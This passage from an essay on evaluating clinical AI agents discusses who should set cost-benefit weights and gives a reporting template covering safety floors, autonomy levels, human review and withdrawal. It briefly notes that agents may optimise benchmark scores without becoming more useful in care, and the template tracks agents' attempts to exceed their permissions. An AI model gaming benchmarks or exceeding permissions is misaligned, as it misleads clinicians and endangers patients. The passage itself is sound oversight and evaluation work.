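Vendors should supply data for the weights but not set them, since they know which weights favour their product. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want clinical panels to define acceptable practice, and those panels would be well placed to set safety floors too. Clinicians have less authority to decide how long patients should wait for a small gain in safety, or how much privacy or human contact they should give up for it. Patients should have a vote on those questions, including patients from groups for whom the agent makes more errors. Managers can set the budget, because they know what else the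 money could buy.

Asking people for weights directly produces arbitrary numbers. It is better to ask how many needless scans they would accept to find one more appendicitis, or how many minutes they would make 100 patients wait to prevent one severe error. The hospital can then check whether differences between people's answers change the decision. If patients value avoiding an error at $20,000 and managers at $5,000, full review is the better choice at either value in the 551-case example, so they don't need to agree on a figure. If managers choose $2,000 instead, the two values lead to different choices at a 50% catch rate, and the hospital should report both results.

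These weights are for choosing a system that many patients will share, and they can't replace an individual patient's preferences. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* describes clinical decisions as trade-offs between risk and benefit that include the patient's own values, so sound reasoning can lead to different decisions. A patient who would accept a small risk to avoid an operation should be able to say so, whatever weights the hospital used when it bought the agent.

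### A one-page reporting template

Evaluators should fix the rules before testing because almost any undominated system can win if the choice of weights is wide enough. For example, the vendor of a deferral system could truthfully report losses calculated at $1,000 per error, while a competitor that relies on full review could use $10,000. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also warn that agents may optimise benchmark scores without becoming more useful in care, so evaluators should publish the separate results behind any total.

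Among existing reporting guidelines, DECIDE-AI addresses early evaluation in live care and TRIPOD-LLM addresses studies of language models, but Fan and colleagues find that none yet fully covers an agent's tools, permissions, memory and record of actions. The template below adds these items and is meant to be used with the guideline for the study's design. Evaluators complete and date the middle column before they see any results.

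| Item | Fix before testing | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task and patients | Clinical task, setting, who is eligible | Number and dates of cases, mix of conditions |
| Agent | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and memory | Any change during the test |
| Autonomy level | A0 to A4 for each action, and which actions need approval | Attempts to exceed permissions, blocked and completed |
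| Responsibility and consent | Named clinician, who can stop the agent, what the hospital tells patients | Time to stop in a drill, requests for a human |
| Safety floors | Highest acceptable rate of severe omissions and commissions, overall and by patient group, and the cases needed to show it | Counts and upper 95% limits |
| Accuracy | Reference diagnosis, judge, number of runs | Sensitivity, specificity and intervals, variation between runs |
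| Computational cost | Hardware, token prices, time limit | Tokens, money, typical and slowest time per case |
| Cost of care | Price list and rule for missing test results | Tests, visits and admissions, with and without prices |
| Human review | Reviewers, time per case, planted errors | Catch rate, wrongful override rate, actual review time |
| Deferral | Confidence signal and threshold | Coverage, errors among kept cases, waiting time |
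| Weights | Exchange rates, who set them, range of disagreement | Ranking at the agreed weights and at both ends of the range |
| Decision rule | Order of steps, and what happens if no system meets the floors | Chosen system, runner-up, and the change in weights that would reverse them |
| Withdrawal | Results that would lower the autonomy level or stop use | Date of the next review and who will conduct it |
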